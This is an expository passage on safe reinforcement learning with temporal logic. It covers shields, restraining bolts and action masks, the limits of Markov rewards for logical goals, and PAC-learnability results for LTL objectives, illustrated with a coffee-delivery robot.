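A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this technique action masking. It works only with learning algorithms that can accept such a list.

A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. It works with any algorithm, even with a finished policy that can't be retrained. But during training, the designer must decide what the agent should learn from an action it chose but didn't carry out. If the robot chooses to drive onto the plant and the shield sends it north, the designer can punish the original choice or credit it with the reward for going north. If the choice gets the reward, the robot may keep choosing the plant forever, since the shield prevents any harm. Punishment doesn't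 guarantee a safe policy either, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training in both cases.

### The coffee robot beside a plant

A robot is in a stretch of corridor three cells long and two lanes wide. The floor slopes south, so a move east or west has a 0.1 chance of carrying the robot one cell south instead. Moves north and south always work. A plant stands directly south of the middle cell of the southern lane, with a wall on either side of it. The robot starts at the western end of the southern lane and has to reach the eastern end.

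In the middle cell, a move east or west could end on the plant, and a move south certainly would. An absolute shield therefore permits only a move north. The robot steps into the northern lane, goes east and comes back down, which takes 4.3 moves on average. Driving straight on would take about 2.1 moves but would break the plant on 10% of runs.

If a cupboard stands in the middle of the northern lane, the absolute shield still lets the robot enter the cell beside the plant, because pushing against the cupboard harms nothing. Once there, the robot may neither go on nor go back, so it stays forever. This satisfies the safety formula G ¬plant, which is all the shield guarantees, but the coffee never arrives.

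Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced shields for settings in which some risk is unavoidable. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as

risk(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), over all next states s′

where V(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from s′. The shield permits an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold δ. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones.

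In the middle cell, the risk of going east is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. With δ = 0.1, the shield allows the move, and the robot gets past the cupboard and delivers on 90% of runs. With δ = 0.05, the shield blocks it and the robot is stuck again.

The threshold limits the risk of each action, not of the whole run. Suppose a longer corridor has five plants in a row and an open northern lane. Each move east past a plant has a risk of 0.1, because the calculation assumes the robot will behave as safely as possible afterwards. The shield with δ = 0.1 permits all five moves, and a robot that makes them all hits a plant with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

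*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem has no perfect solution. Its counterexample can be adapted to the office. A lift takes the robot to one of two floors with equal probability, and on each floor a short cut always breaks a plant. The manager accepts a total risk of 50%, so a policy that takes the short cut on only one of the floors is acceptable. A shield that never interferes with an acceptable policy has to allow both short cuts, but then a robot that takes the short cut on whichever floor it reaches breaks a plant on every run. The shield observes only the current run, so it has no information about what the robot would have done on the other floor.

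Heck and colleagues therefore offer compromises. One shield uses worst-case assumptions about everything it can't observe. It keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their experiments it permitted only what an absolute shield permits. Another starts out strict and permits more as it processes records of past runs. It also keeps the risk within the limit, but may need a very large number of records.

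### When the guard's model is wrong

An absolute shield uses only the fact that the robot can slip, so a wrong probability does no harm. But a probabilistic shield depends on the probability being right, so if the true chance of slipping is 0.2, the shield with δ = 0.1 lets the robot take twice the accepted risk. Both kinds fail if the model leaves out an outcome, for instance because a cleaner has moved the plants.

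Alshiekh and colleagues' construction makes such an omission worse. It counts any observation that contradicts the model as a win for the agent, because they require the shield to work only in environments that fit the model. The shield then permits every action. If a faulty valve let in three litres a second, the shield could stop restricting the valve when the tank was close to overflowing. Alechina and Logan call this choice debatable, and it is hard to defend in a real installation, where an unexpected reading is a reason to stop the machine.

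When no model is available, *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) infers an automaton while the agent learns. This saves engineers work, but a model inferred from experience can miss a danger that hasn't yet occurred. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that a guard needs some prior model. If the safe actions depend on the state, the guard can't identify them without some information about their effects.

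### Restraining bolts

A restraining bolt, named after a device that limits what droids can do in *Star Wars*, doesn't need a model. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo and colleagues imagine a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. It senses its own position and the locations of people and items, and earns a reward for each delivery. The host wants every guest to get exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol. The robot can't perceive age or remember who has had what, so the bolt has its own sensors for identity, age and items received, and uses their readings to evaluate a formula that expresses the host's requirements.

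The bolt gives the robot extra reward when a run satisfies the formula, and it also supplies the current state of the formula's automaton. The robot then learns as it would with a reward machine, but without access to the propositions. Nobody has to describe how the robot's sensors relate to the bolt's, because both respond to the same world. In a simulation with two guests, the robot took about a minute to find a policy that satisfied the formula. De Giacomo and colleagues also attached the same bolt to two different players of the video game Breakout, one of which could shoot at the bricks, and both learned to clear the columns from left to right.

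The simulated guests sat in fixed places, so the robot could learn which seat should get juice. If the guests changed seats for each party, the robot couldn't identify the guests it should refuse alcohol, because the bolt gives it progress on the formula and not anyone's age.

Because the bolt acts through reward, it can't stop a bad action. De Giacomo and colleagues state that they don't guarantee compliance during or after training. The designer also has to know roughly how large the robot's own rewards are, so that the bolt's rewards can be made large enough to offset them. This brings back the problem of choosing a penalty for breaking plants.

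### Masks that look at the past

Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, keep the bolt's separate sensors but forbid actions outright. The designer writes one formula about the past for each action, and the agent may take the action only when its formula is true. For the water tank, with ⊖ for "in the previous state", the formulas are

open: level ≤ 93 ∧ (close → ⊖close ∧ ⊖⊖close)

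close: level ≥ 4 ∧ (open → ⊖open ∧ ⊖⊖open)

The agent may open the valve if the level is at most 93 litres and the valve, if closed, has been closed for three steps. A program can evaluate such formulas using only the current observation and the truth values of their parts one step earlier. The extra information in each state therefore grows in proportion to the length of the formulas, and nobody has to build or solve a game. Varricchione and colleagues prove that masks can express the same constraints as shields, and that an agent can still learn the best policy among those that obey the mask.

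The saving comes partly from moving work to the designer. A shield's synthesis program derives the limit of 93 litres from the model, whereas the designer of a mask has to know it. The designer must also make sure that the formulas never forbid every action at once. Suppose the agent opens the valve at 93 litres and the level rises to 95 within a second. The first formula now forbids "open" because the level is too high, and the second forbids "close" because the valve has been open for only one second. Unless the agent has a third action that leaves the valve as it is, it has no permitted move. Varricchione and colleagues assume that at least one action is always available, whereas solving a safety game checks this automatically.

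| Guard | What people must supply | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute shield | A safety formula and every possible outcome of each action | No violation during or after training, if the model omits nothing |
| Probabilistic shield with a threshold per action | The same, with correct probabilities | A limit on the risk of each action, but not on the total |
| Restraining bolt | A formula, sensors for its propositions and the rough size of the agent's rewards | No limit on violations; the optimal policy takes the bolt's rewards into account |
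| Pure-past mask | A correct formula for every action and sensors for its propositions | The agent takes only permitted actions, which are safe if the formulas are |

All four also depend on a formula that says what its author meant.

### Measured effects

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on robots in two grids, a simulated car, the video game Seaquest and the water tank. They report that synthesizing a shield took two seconds or less for the grids, the car and the tank. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation without changing the score. Shielded and unshielded learners both found an optimal policy for the tank, but the shielded ones did so much sooner.

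One of the grids tested large penalties for unsafe actions as an alternative to shielding. A shielded learner and an unshielded learner with ordinary penalties both reached the highest score, but an unshielded learner with large penalties did not. This is evidence that raising a penalty until the agent avoids unsafe actions can lower its performance, at least in a grid of 81 cells.

The other grid showed that a shield can hinder learning. The agent could submit either one action or a ranked list of three, from which the post-shield took the first safe action. Only the agent that submitted three actions and was not punished when the shield corrected it found the shortest path. The other shielded agents settled on worse paths.

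In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in *Communications of the ACM*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain that visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task, and that a restrictive shield can keep it from exploring enough to find the best policy. Alechina and Logan reproduce the review's two experiments, in which a simulated drone delivers packages among buildings.

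In the first task, another drone tried to hit the agent. Without a shield, the agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded agent. The shielded agent never collided and learned in a fraction of the time, because it only had to learn the delivery.

In the second, wind displaces the drone with a probability of 5% in each cell. The researchers limited the risk over the next 20 steps to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Lower limits led to fewer crashes during training. With a limit of 0, the drone flew around a building and ended with a lower reward. With 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings, keeping slightly farther from them than the unshielded drone did. It also learned faster than the unshielded drone and received a higher reward. Whether this level of risk is acceptable depends on who is below the drone.

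In an experiment by Pranger and Könighofer that resembles the coffee robot's corridor, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava. It has a 0.1 chance of slipping, and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for touching the lava. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and touched the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training. In a second environment, where an opponent patrols a fixed route, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent effectively, while the shielded agent with a threshold of 0 soon reached the goal reliably.

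Könighofer co-authored all three papers. All the tests were simulations in which the shield's model was accurate or deliberately cautious. In Pranger and Könighofer's tests, a program generates the model from the environment's own definition, so the two match by construction. The results are good evidence that shields work when the model is right, but they can't show how well shields work when it is wrong. The same software now lets users add a shield to standard Python training code in a few lines. Outside the supplied grid worlds, users still have to write the model and a function that translates observations into its states. The software also lists every state individually, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts it to small state spaces.

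### Guarantees for general AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes the same division of labour for AI systems in general. The approach requires a world model describing how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defining acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. The three parts correspond to a shield's abstract model, formula and game solver. The scale differs, because the world model might have to cover people, markets or living cells instead of a corridor.

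Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies only to a model of the world. He argues that for the most serious risks, such as the effect of a new molecule on the human body, nobody has a precise enough model or could measure the starting conditions well enough to use one. Defenders can answer that a cautious model need not be precise, since an absolute shield works without probabilities. But a cautious model allows for more outcomes, so the guard forbids more actions. A guard that allowed for every possible effect of a new drug would forbid giving it to anyone, much as the absolute shield leaves the robot standing at the cupboard.

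The proposal is still a research programme. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a project Dalrymple designed. Its first intended applications were bounded ones, such as balancing an electricity grid. Engineers can at least list the states and limits of a grid, but nobody can yet do that for an assistant that writes software and sends messages on the open internet.

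## Can a reward function express every logical goal?

If every formula had an equivalent reward function, temporal logic would be only a convenient way to write rewards. Whether every formula has one depends partly on what counts as expressing a goal. If the goal is a particular deterministic policy, a reward of 1 for the action it chooses in each state and 0 for any other action makes that policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore call this version of the problem rather trivial. It is also of little use, because a designer who already knows the right action in every state doesn't need reinforcement learning.

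### Three kinds of task

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, David Abel and six colleagues considered three richer kinds of task and proved that each includes tasks no Markov reward can capture. The first kind is a set of acceptable policies, which should all be optimal while every other policy is suboptimal. The second is a ranking of policies. The third is a ranking of runs of a fixed length, which might put runs that reach the goal safely within thirty steps first, followed by runs that get halfway within twenty.

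One of their examples is a grid in which the agent must always move in the same direction, whichever it chooses. A smaller version fits in the office. The coffee robot passes two junctions and can keep left or right at each. To be predictable for people in the corridor, it should keep to the same side at both. Let l₁ and r₁ be the rewards for left and right at the first junction, and l₂ and r₂ those at the second, already discounted. Then

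(l₁ + l₂) + (r₁ + r₂) = (l₁ + r₂) + (r₁ + l₂)

The left side adds up the returns of the two acceptable policies, and the right side adds up those of the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, the left side would be larger, but the sides are equal because they contain the same four numbers. The first turn reverses a preference about the second, which violates Bowling and colleagues' axiom of temporal γ-indifference.

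In another of Abel's examples, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, and the designer accepts just one of them. The policies produce exactly the same runs, so no reward can separate them. This example is less troubling because no formula can separate them either.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It first calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, counting later visits for less, so that the policy's value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. It does the same for the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. It then seeks rewards that give all acceptable policies the same value and every fringe policy a value at least ε lower, with ε as large as possible. This is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. If the largest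 ε is positive, the rewards work; otherwise, no reward does. At the two junctions, the equation above forces ε to be 0.

Checking the fringe is enough because a policy in an MDP is optimal if no change to its action in a single state improves it. On the 100-cell grid with four actions, only 300 of the 4¹⁰⁰ policies differ from a given policy in exactly one cell. But the algorithm needs the transition probabilities and a list of the acceptable policies, and few managers could supply either. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

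They then drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and ran the algorithm on 200 sets per setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside hand-picked examples, although a random set of policies may not resemble anything people want.

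### Which gaps memory closes

Like the coffee bit earlier, one extra bit that records which side the robot chose first solves the junction problem. The reward can then be 1 for choosing the same side again.

Memory can also help with attitudes to risk. A cautious manager may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this caution with a curve f that flattens as the return G grows, so that f(11) is less than twice f(5). Skalse and Abate prove that, for any of the standard curves, no Markov reward has f(G) as its return if the discount factor is at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, one return is a positive constant times the other, plus another constant. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worthwhile may depend on how much reward the robot has already collected. For a task that ends,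 a designer can add the running total to the state and give a reward of f of the total at the end. This requires a separate copy of each state for every possible total.

Memory of a single run doesn't help with preferences about averages over many runs, such as the office manager's limit on risk. Skalse and Abate show more generally that a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several objectives only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of them.

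*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) gives a simple example of a goal that neither reward functions nor formulas can express. Suppose a manager wants deliveries on at least 90% of runs and doesn't care how far the robot exceeds that figure. If a successful run scores g and a failed one scores b, a policy that succeeds with probability p has an expected score of b + p(g − b). This score either changes with every change in p or never changes, so it can't stay level only above 0.9. The probability of satisfying a formula has the same limitation.

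Some goals concern what the robot could do rather than what it does. Skalse and Abate call them modal, and their example is an instruction always to be *able* to return to the start. In a known building, a designer can list the cells from which the robot could never get back and penalise entering them, but no single reward function captures the instruction in every building. LTL can't express it either, because LTL describes only what happens on a run. The formula G F start would make the robot keep going back, when the instruction requires only that it be able to. Branching-time logics such as computation tree logic can describe what is possible, so this gap is a reason to prefer them to both rewards and LTL.

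Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating objectives by which rankings of policies each can express. They chose rankings because training often stops short of the best policy, and the objective should still favour better policies over worse ones when it does. They considered only policies that depend solely on the current state.

LTL and discounted reward differ in a way that extra memory can't remove. Suppose the robot waits outside the office and enters with probability p at each step. The formula F office holds with probability 1 for every p above 0 and with probability 0 if p is 0. A policy's discounted value under a reward machine changes only slightly when the policy changes slightly. If the machine gives the same value to every policy with p above 0, it must also give that value to the policy with p = 0, so it can't match the formula's ranking.

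Rewards can also express preferences that LTL can't, so neither language contains the other. An LTL formula scores each run 0 or 1, so when the environment and policies are deterministic, it can't put three policies in strict order. For instance, it can't rank delivery in 10, 14 and 20 steps, which an ordinary discounted reward can.

### How discounting reverses the order of policies

Discounting can favour a policy that is less likely to satisfy the formula, as in the example of the risky short cut past a plant. This can also happen when the goal is only to arrive eventually, as in this example adapted from Jothimurugan and colleagues. The robot is in the lobby, and its goal is F office. Action a₁ is to take an old lift, which reaches the office with probability 0.5 and otherwise jams for good. Action a₂ is to go to a door that opens with probability ε = 0.05 at each step. The door eventually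 opens with probability 1, so a₂ is the better choice.

Let the reward be 1 for every step that begins in the office, where the robot then stays, and let γ be 0.9. The value g of being in the office satisfies g = 1 + 0.9g, so g = 10. The value w of waiting at the door satisfies

w = 0.9 × (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × w)

which gives w = 0.45 / 0.145, or about 3.10. Both actions take one step, so their values in the lobby are

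a₁: 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5

a₂: 0.9 × 3.10 ≈ 2.8

An agent that maximises this reward takes the lift and gets stuck half the time. In general, a₂ has the higher value only if ε is greater than (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.11 for γ = 0.9 and about 0.01 for γ = 0.99. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 therefore solves the problem for this door, but not for one that opens on average once in 200 steps.

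A designer might try other numbers, such as a penalty for getting stuck. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no choice of numbers works for all transition probabilities. Their theorem concerns the goal of reaching a state in which a proposition b is true:

For some choice of states S, actions A, initial state s₀ and labelling function L, every pair of a reward machine R and a discount factor γ fails for some transition probabilities P. With those probabilities, some policy is optimal for (R, γ) in the MDP (S, A, s₀, P, L) but does not maximise the probability of reaching b.

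The lift and the door can illustrate the proof. Suppose the lift always works and the door never opens. The reward machine must then give the lift a higher return than the door, by some amount d, or waiting at the door would be optimal. Because of discounting, there is a step t after which all remaining rewards together are worth at most d/2. Now let the door open, but so rarely that the robot is almost certainly still waiting at step t. Waiting now reaches the office with probability 1, but its return can have risen by only a little more than d/2. Finally, give the lift a tiny chance of jamming. The lift still has the higher return, even though it is now less likely than waiting to get the robot to the office.

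The proof doesn't rely on the reward machine having finitely many states, so it also covers discounted rewards that depend on the whole history. Alur and colleagues say that it adapts easily to safety goals. The theorem rules out a translation that works when the designer must fix the reward before knowing the probabilities, as is usual in reinforcement learning. It doesn't show that a *known* MDP lacks a suitable reward.

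Dropping the discount removes the preference for speed, as it did for tasks that end, but the robot may then wait forever. Suppose it earns 1 only on first entering the office and can stand still outside. Standing still leads to a state of equal value, so the table may rate "stay" as highly as "enter". Discounting breaks this tie. It also makes it possible to learn from a bounded number of samples, as *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves for reward machines.

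### Ways around the theorem

Researchers have responded by adding a deadline, adjusting the discount, changing the meaning of the formula or averaging rewards. The next table applies these ideas to the lift and the door.

| Objective | Lift (a₁) | Door (a₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of ever reaching the office | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability of reaching it within 10 steps | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Probability of reaching it within 50 steps | 0.5 | 0.92 |
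| Discounted reward, γ = 0.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Discounted reward, γ = 0.99 | 49.5 | 82.4 |
| Eventual discounting, γ = 0.9 | 5 | 10 |
| Discounted LTL, factor 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Average reward per step | 0.5 | 1 |

A deadline of H steps ends the task, so a reward of 1 for a successful run is again an exact translation, as Jothimurugan and colleagues point out. The state must then include the time as well as the automaton's state. The designer must also choose H, and with any deadline shorter than 15 steps, the lift is the right choice. Endless tasks such as a patrol have no natural deadline.

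A designer can instead fit the discount to the MDP. Jothimurugan and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Alper Kamil Bozkurt and others with showing that any LTL formula can be translated into discounted reward, with a discount factor that depends on the transition probabilities. But someone who doesn't know how often the door opens can't calculate the right factor. Choosing one extremely close to 1 to be safe makes learning slow and can make it unstable. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) similarly objects that existing methods with proofs of optimality need too many samples, and that users can't tell how to choose the settings on which the proofs depend.

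Eventual discounting, which Cameron Voloshin and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the discount only at steps that count towards the goal. Waiting at the door does not reduce the return, so the values in the table are exactly ten times the probabilities of success. The drawback is that the robot does not gain a higher return by finishing sooner, though the original formula does not favour speed either.

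Discounted LTL, which Alur and others studied in 2023, puts the discount into the logic. Reaching the office at step k is then worth 0.9ᵏ instead of 1. This makes the translation into discounted reward direct, but only by changing the goal. The lift is the correct choice under the new definition. That suits a manager who would accept some failures in exchange for speed, but not one who wants the best chance of reaching the office eventually, however long it takes.

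### Automata for endless tasks

A patrol needs a different kind of automaton, because an infinite trace has no final state to check. A Büchi automaton has some marked states and accepts a trace if the run visits at least one of them infinitely often. For G F office, the automaton needs only one marked state, which it enters at every office visit. But a deterministic Büchi automaton, which has only one possible move for each label, can't check some LTL formulas, such as F G ¬lobby, which requires the robot to stay out of the lobby from some point on.

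Deterministic Rabin automata can check every LTL formula. They use pairs of "good" and "bad" sets of states, and accept a trace if, for at least one pair, the run visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. In 2014, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues turned this condition into rewards, positive for good states and negative for bad ones. In 2019, Ernst Moritz Hahn and colleagues showed that maximizing such rewards can produce the wrong policy.

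A small example shows how this can happen. The robot should visit the office infinitely often and the lobby only finitely often. It earns 1 for each step in the office and loses c for each step in the lobby. It can enter a one-way loop of 20 office cells and one lobby cell, which it will circle forever. Or it can go through a door that locks behind it and leaves it in the office or in the lobby for good, with equal probability. The average rewards per step are

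loop: (20 − c)/21

door: (1 − c)/2

The loop never satisfies the formula, and the door satisfies it half the time. But the loop's average reward is higher by 19(1 + c)/42, which is positive for every penalty c ≥ 0. Raising the penalty widens the gap, because the door's failed runs spend all their time in the lobby. A discount factor close to 1 gives the same ranking. Alur and colleagues note that some translations have guarantees only if the best policy satisfies the formula with certainty, and no policy does so here.

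In 2019 Hahn's group and another led by Hosein Hasanbeig used limit-deterministic Büchi automata instead. Such an automaton has an initial part and a final part, which contains all the marked states. For this task, the robot can declare at any time that it won't enter the lobby again, which moves the automaton to the final part. Any later visit to the lobby is a permanent failure. The declaration is an extra action for the learner, and everything else in the automaton is deterministic. On the loop, the robot makes at most 20 marked visits before it fails, but behind the door it can make infinitely many if it lands in the office. The reward no longer has to balance good visits against bad ones.

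This works only if the robot can make its declarations without knowing the future and still achieve the highest possible probability of success. Researchers call automata with this property "good for MDPs".

The learner still needs a numerical reward for "infinitely often". Hahn and colleagues end the run in success with a small probability q at each marked visit. A run with infinitely many marked visits then ends in success with probability 1, but a run that makes many marked visits before failing is also likely to end in success. Suppose one patrol route uses a lift that has a 0.1% chance of jamming for good after each office visit, so it almost surely fails in the end. Another route is better, with only a single 20% risk of failure at the start. With q = 1%, the first route scores 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 91%, and the second scores 80%. With q = 0.01%, the first route's score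 drops to 9%. The designer therefore has to know roughly how often the lift jams to choose q. A smaller q also delays success, which takes an average of 10,000 office visits at q = 0.01% on a run that never fails. Eventual discounting has the same difficulty on patrols. With γ = 0.99, it gives the first route about 91 and the second 80.

### Average reward

Averaging the reward over an endless run removes the preference for early success. To translate F office, Alur and colleagues use a two-state reward machine that gives 0 per step until the robot first enters the office and 1 per step from then on, wherever it goes. The long-run average is 1 if the robot ever gets there and 0 otherwise, so the expected average is the probability of success. Swapping the two rewards gives a translation for safety goals.

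The same approach fails for G F office. Alur and colleagues prove that no single reward machine that reads only the labels yields an optimal policy in every MDP. Such a machine has to give a higher average reward to a robot that is always in the office than to one that never is. A robot that visits the office once in a million steps satisfies the formula, but it can earn almost the same average as one that never visits. Another policy might keep the robot in the office permanently, but with a small risk of breaking down at the start. If that risk is small enough, this policy earns a higher average than the policy of rare visits, even though the rare visits satisfy the formula with certainty.

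The proof doesn't rule out a machine built for one set of states and actions. In 2024 Xuan-Bach Le and colleagues constructed such machines for all ω-regular goals, a class of properties of infinite traces that includes everything LTL can express. They also proved that a learner can approach an optimal policy in the limit by solving a series of discounted problems. The learner doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, but each machine works for only one environment, and convergence in the limit doesn't establish when training can stop.

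Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, restrict the goals and the environments instead. They consider "absolute liveness" goals, which no finite beginning can spoil. They also assume that the robot can get from any state to any other, or a slightly weaker condition. This rules out lifts that jam for good. Even then, taking the product of the environment and the automaton can create states with no way back, so they design the reward machine to avoid this. The robot can then learn in one continuous run, without anyone returning it to the start. In their experiments, the method reliably found optimal policies, including in cases where earlier methods failed.

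Kazemi and colleagues' method can also maximise a second reward among the policies that best satisfy the formula. The manager could use it to put the patrol first and low energy use second. But she couldn't use it for the original coffee task, because one broken plant violates that task's formula forever.

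## Can a logical goal be learned with guarantees?

If a learner approaches the best policy only in the limit, the manager never knows when she can stop training and trust the robot. She would prefer to know in advance how many training steps are enough. Researchers can give her that number for discounted reward, but not for most temporal-logic goals unless she already knows something about the building.

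### What a PAC guarantee promises

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, traces the idea to Leslie Valiant's work on learning to classify examples. The user chooses an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm's designers state how many samples N it needs, where a sample is one observed transition. If V(π) is the value of a policy, V\* is the highest possible value and π̂ is the learned policy, the promise is

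P( V(π̂) ≥ V\* − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

A policy's value for a formula is the probability that the policy satisfies it. Suppose the best policy delivers coffee on 97% of runs. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, training must have at least a 90% chance of producing a policy that delivers coffee on at least 92% of runs.

The guarantee must hold in every MDP with the given numbers of states and actions. N may depend on those numbers, ε, δ and the goal, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

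Such a guarantee is possible with discounted reward because rewards far in the future add little to the return. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, everything after the first H steps adds at most 0.9ᴴ × 10. For H = 66 this is less than 0.01, so the learner can treat the task as if it ended after 66 steps. A transition with a probability of one in a million has less than a 0.007% chance of occurring in that time, so a learner that has never observed it can still estimate the value of each policy almost correctly.

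### Two buildings that look the same

The formula F office has no such cut-off. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that this makes a PAC guarantee impossible. Their proof uses a pair of MDPs that can be pictured as two buildings.

Each building has a lobby with a red button and a blue button. In the first building, each press of the red button lets the robot into the office with probability x, and each press of the blue button drops it into a cellar with probability x. Otherwise nothing happens. The cellar has no exit. In the second building, the effects of the two buttons are swapped.

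A robot that always presses red reaches the office with probability 1 in the first building and never reaches it in the second. More generally, every policy π satisfies

V₁(π) + V₂(π) = 1

where V₁ and V₂ are its probabilities of success in the two buildings. The robot eventually leaves the lobby in both, and the press that moves it leads to the office in one building and to the cellar in the other. If ε is below ½, no policy can be near-optimal in both buildings.

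Until a press has an effect, the learner's records are equally likely in both buildings, so it can only guess. The probability that N presses all have no effect is (1 − x)ᴺ. In at least one of the buildings, the learner therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − x)ᴺ, and keeping this below δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − x)

If x is one in a million, 10,000 presses reveal the difference only about 1% of the time. Reducing the failure probability to 10% takes at least 1.6 million presses. For any N the designers state, x could be small enough to make that N inadequate.

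In the same buildings, the guarantee for discounted reward can hold even if the robot ends up in the cellar. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for entering the office, pressing the correct button has a value of about 0.00001 and pressing the wrong one has a value of 0, so either choice counts as near-optimal.

### Which formulas are learnable

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, which means that the first H steps of a trace, for some fixed H, always determine whether the trace satisfies it. The formula coffee ∧ X coffee, which requires the robot to be at the machine for the first two steps, is finitary. F office and G ¬plant are not, because no fixed number of steps can rule out a later arrival or accident. The full coffee formula and the patrol formula G F office are not finitary either.

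The proof extends the two-building example to every formula that isn't finitary. Each such formula has a stretch of trace that can repeat any number of times without settling whether the formula is satisfied. For G ¬plant, the stretch is a step on which nothing happens. An endless series of these steps satisfies the formula, but a broken plant after any finite number of them would still violate it. Yang and colleagues label the lobby with such a stretch and choose the other rooms' labels so that the agent satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches the right room. Alur and colleagues proved at about the same time that no PAC algorithm covers all safety goals. Yang and colleagues' theorem is stronger because it applies to each non-finitary formula separately.

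For a finitary formula, the product with an automaton gives an ordinary reward problem of fixed length, for which PAC algorithms already exist.

In 2023, Yang and colleagues gave a general condition for learnability. A goal is PAC-learnable if, for every ε, there is a number H such that any two runs with the same first H steps receive scores within ε of each other. Discounted reward meets this condition. An LTL formula scores each run 0 or 1, so it meets the condition only if the first H steps always settle its score, which is true only of finitary formulas. Geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator expires after a random number of steps, also meets the condition, but its formulas differ in meaning from those of LTL, so the guarantee applies to a changed goal.

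The 2021 paper also tested whether existing algorithms depend on x in practice. It covered all 15 combinations of five ways of turning formulas into rewards and three learning algorithms. In the two-button problem, x ranged from 0.1 down to 0.001 and training from 10 to 100,000 samples. The researchers repeated the training many times to estimate how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best. For each x, this share rose towards 1 with more samples, but smaller values of x required more samples. A grid with traps gave similar results.

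The paper calls this growth exponential, though its lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/x. For 90% reliability, the bound is 16 samples at x = 0.1 and about 1,600 at x = 0.001. Either way, a user who doesn't know x can't tell how much training is enough.

### What an engineer would have to know

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in every possible environment. Engineers can recover a guarantee by excluding some environments, if they know enough to do so.

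If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, 688 tries of an action will reveal any given outcome with a probability of at least 99.9%. An engineer who wrote the simulator can read this minimum from the code. In a real building, someone can measure how often a robot's wheels slip, but not how often unobserved events occur. An error in the minimum is also hard to notice, because if the rarest outcome has a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, 688 tries will miss it about half the time.

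In 2019, Pranav Ashok and colleagues published a more conservative algorithm, which trains for a set time and then reports the error bound ε that it can justify. This bound may be 1, in which case the result carries no guarantee.

Engineers may know which transitions are possible without knowing their probabilities. That knowledge would solve the two-button problem immediately, because only one of the buttons can lead to the office. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) points out that the graph of possible transitions is enough to determine the states from which some policy satisfies an LTL goal with probability 1. If the initial state is one of them, a program can find such a policy without estimating any probabilities.

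Knowing the graph is not enough when every policy carries some risk. Suppose both buttons can lead to either room. When the red button has an effect, it leads to the office 90% of the time in the first building and 10% of the time in the second. For the blue button, these probabilities are swapped. The two buildings now have identical graphs, so the learner again has to wait for rare events to tell them apart. An engineer can get much of an office robot's graph from a floor plan, but the plan omits jammed lifts and failed sensors.

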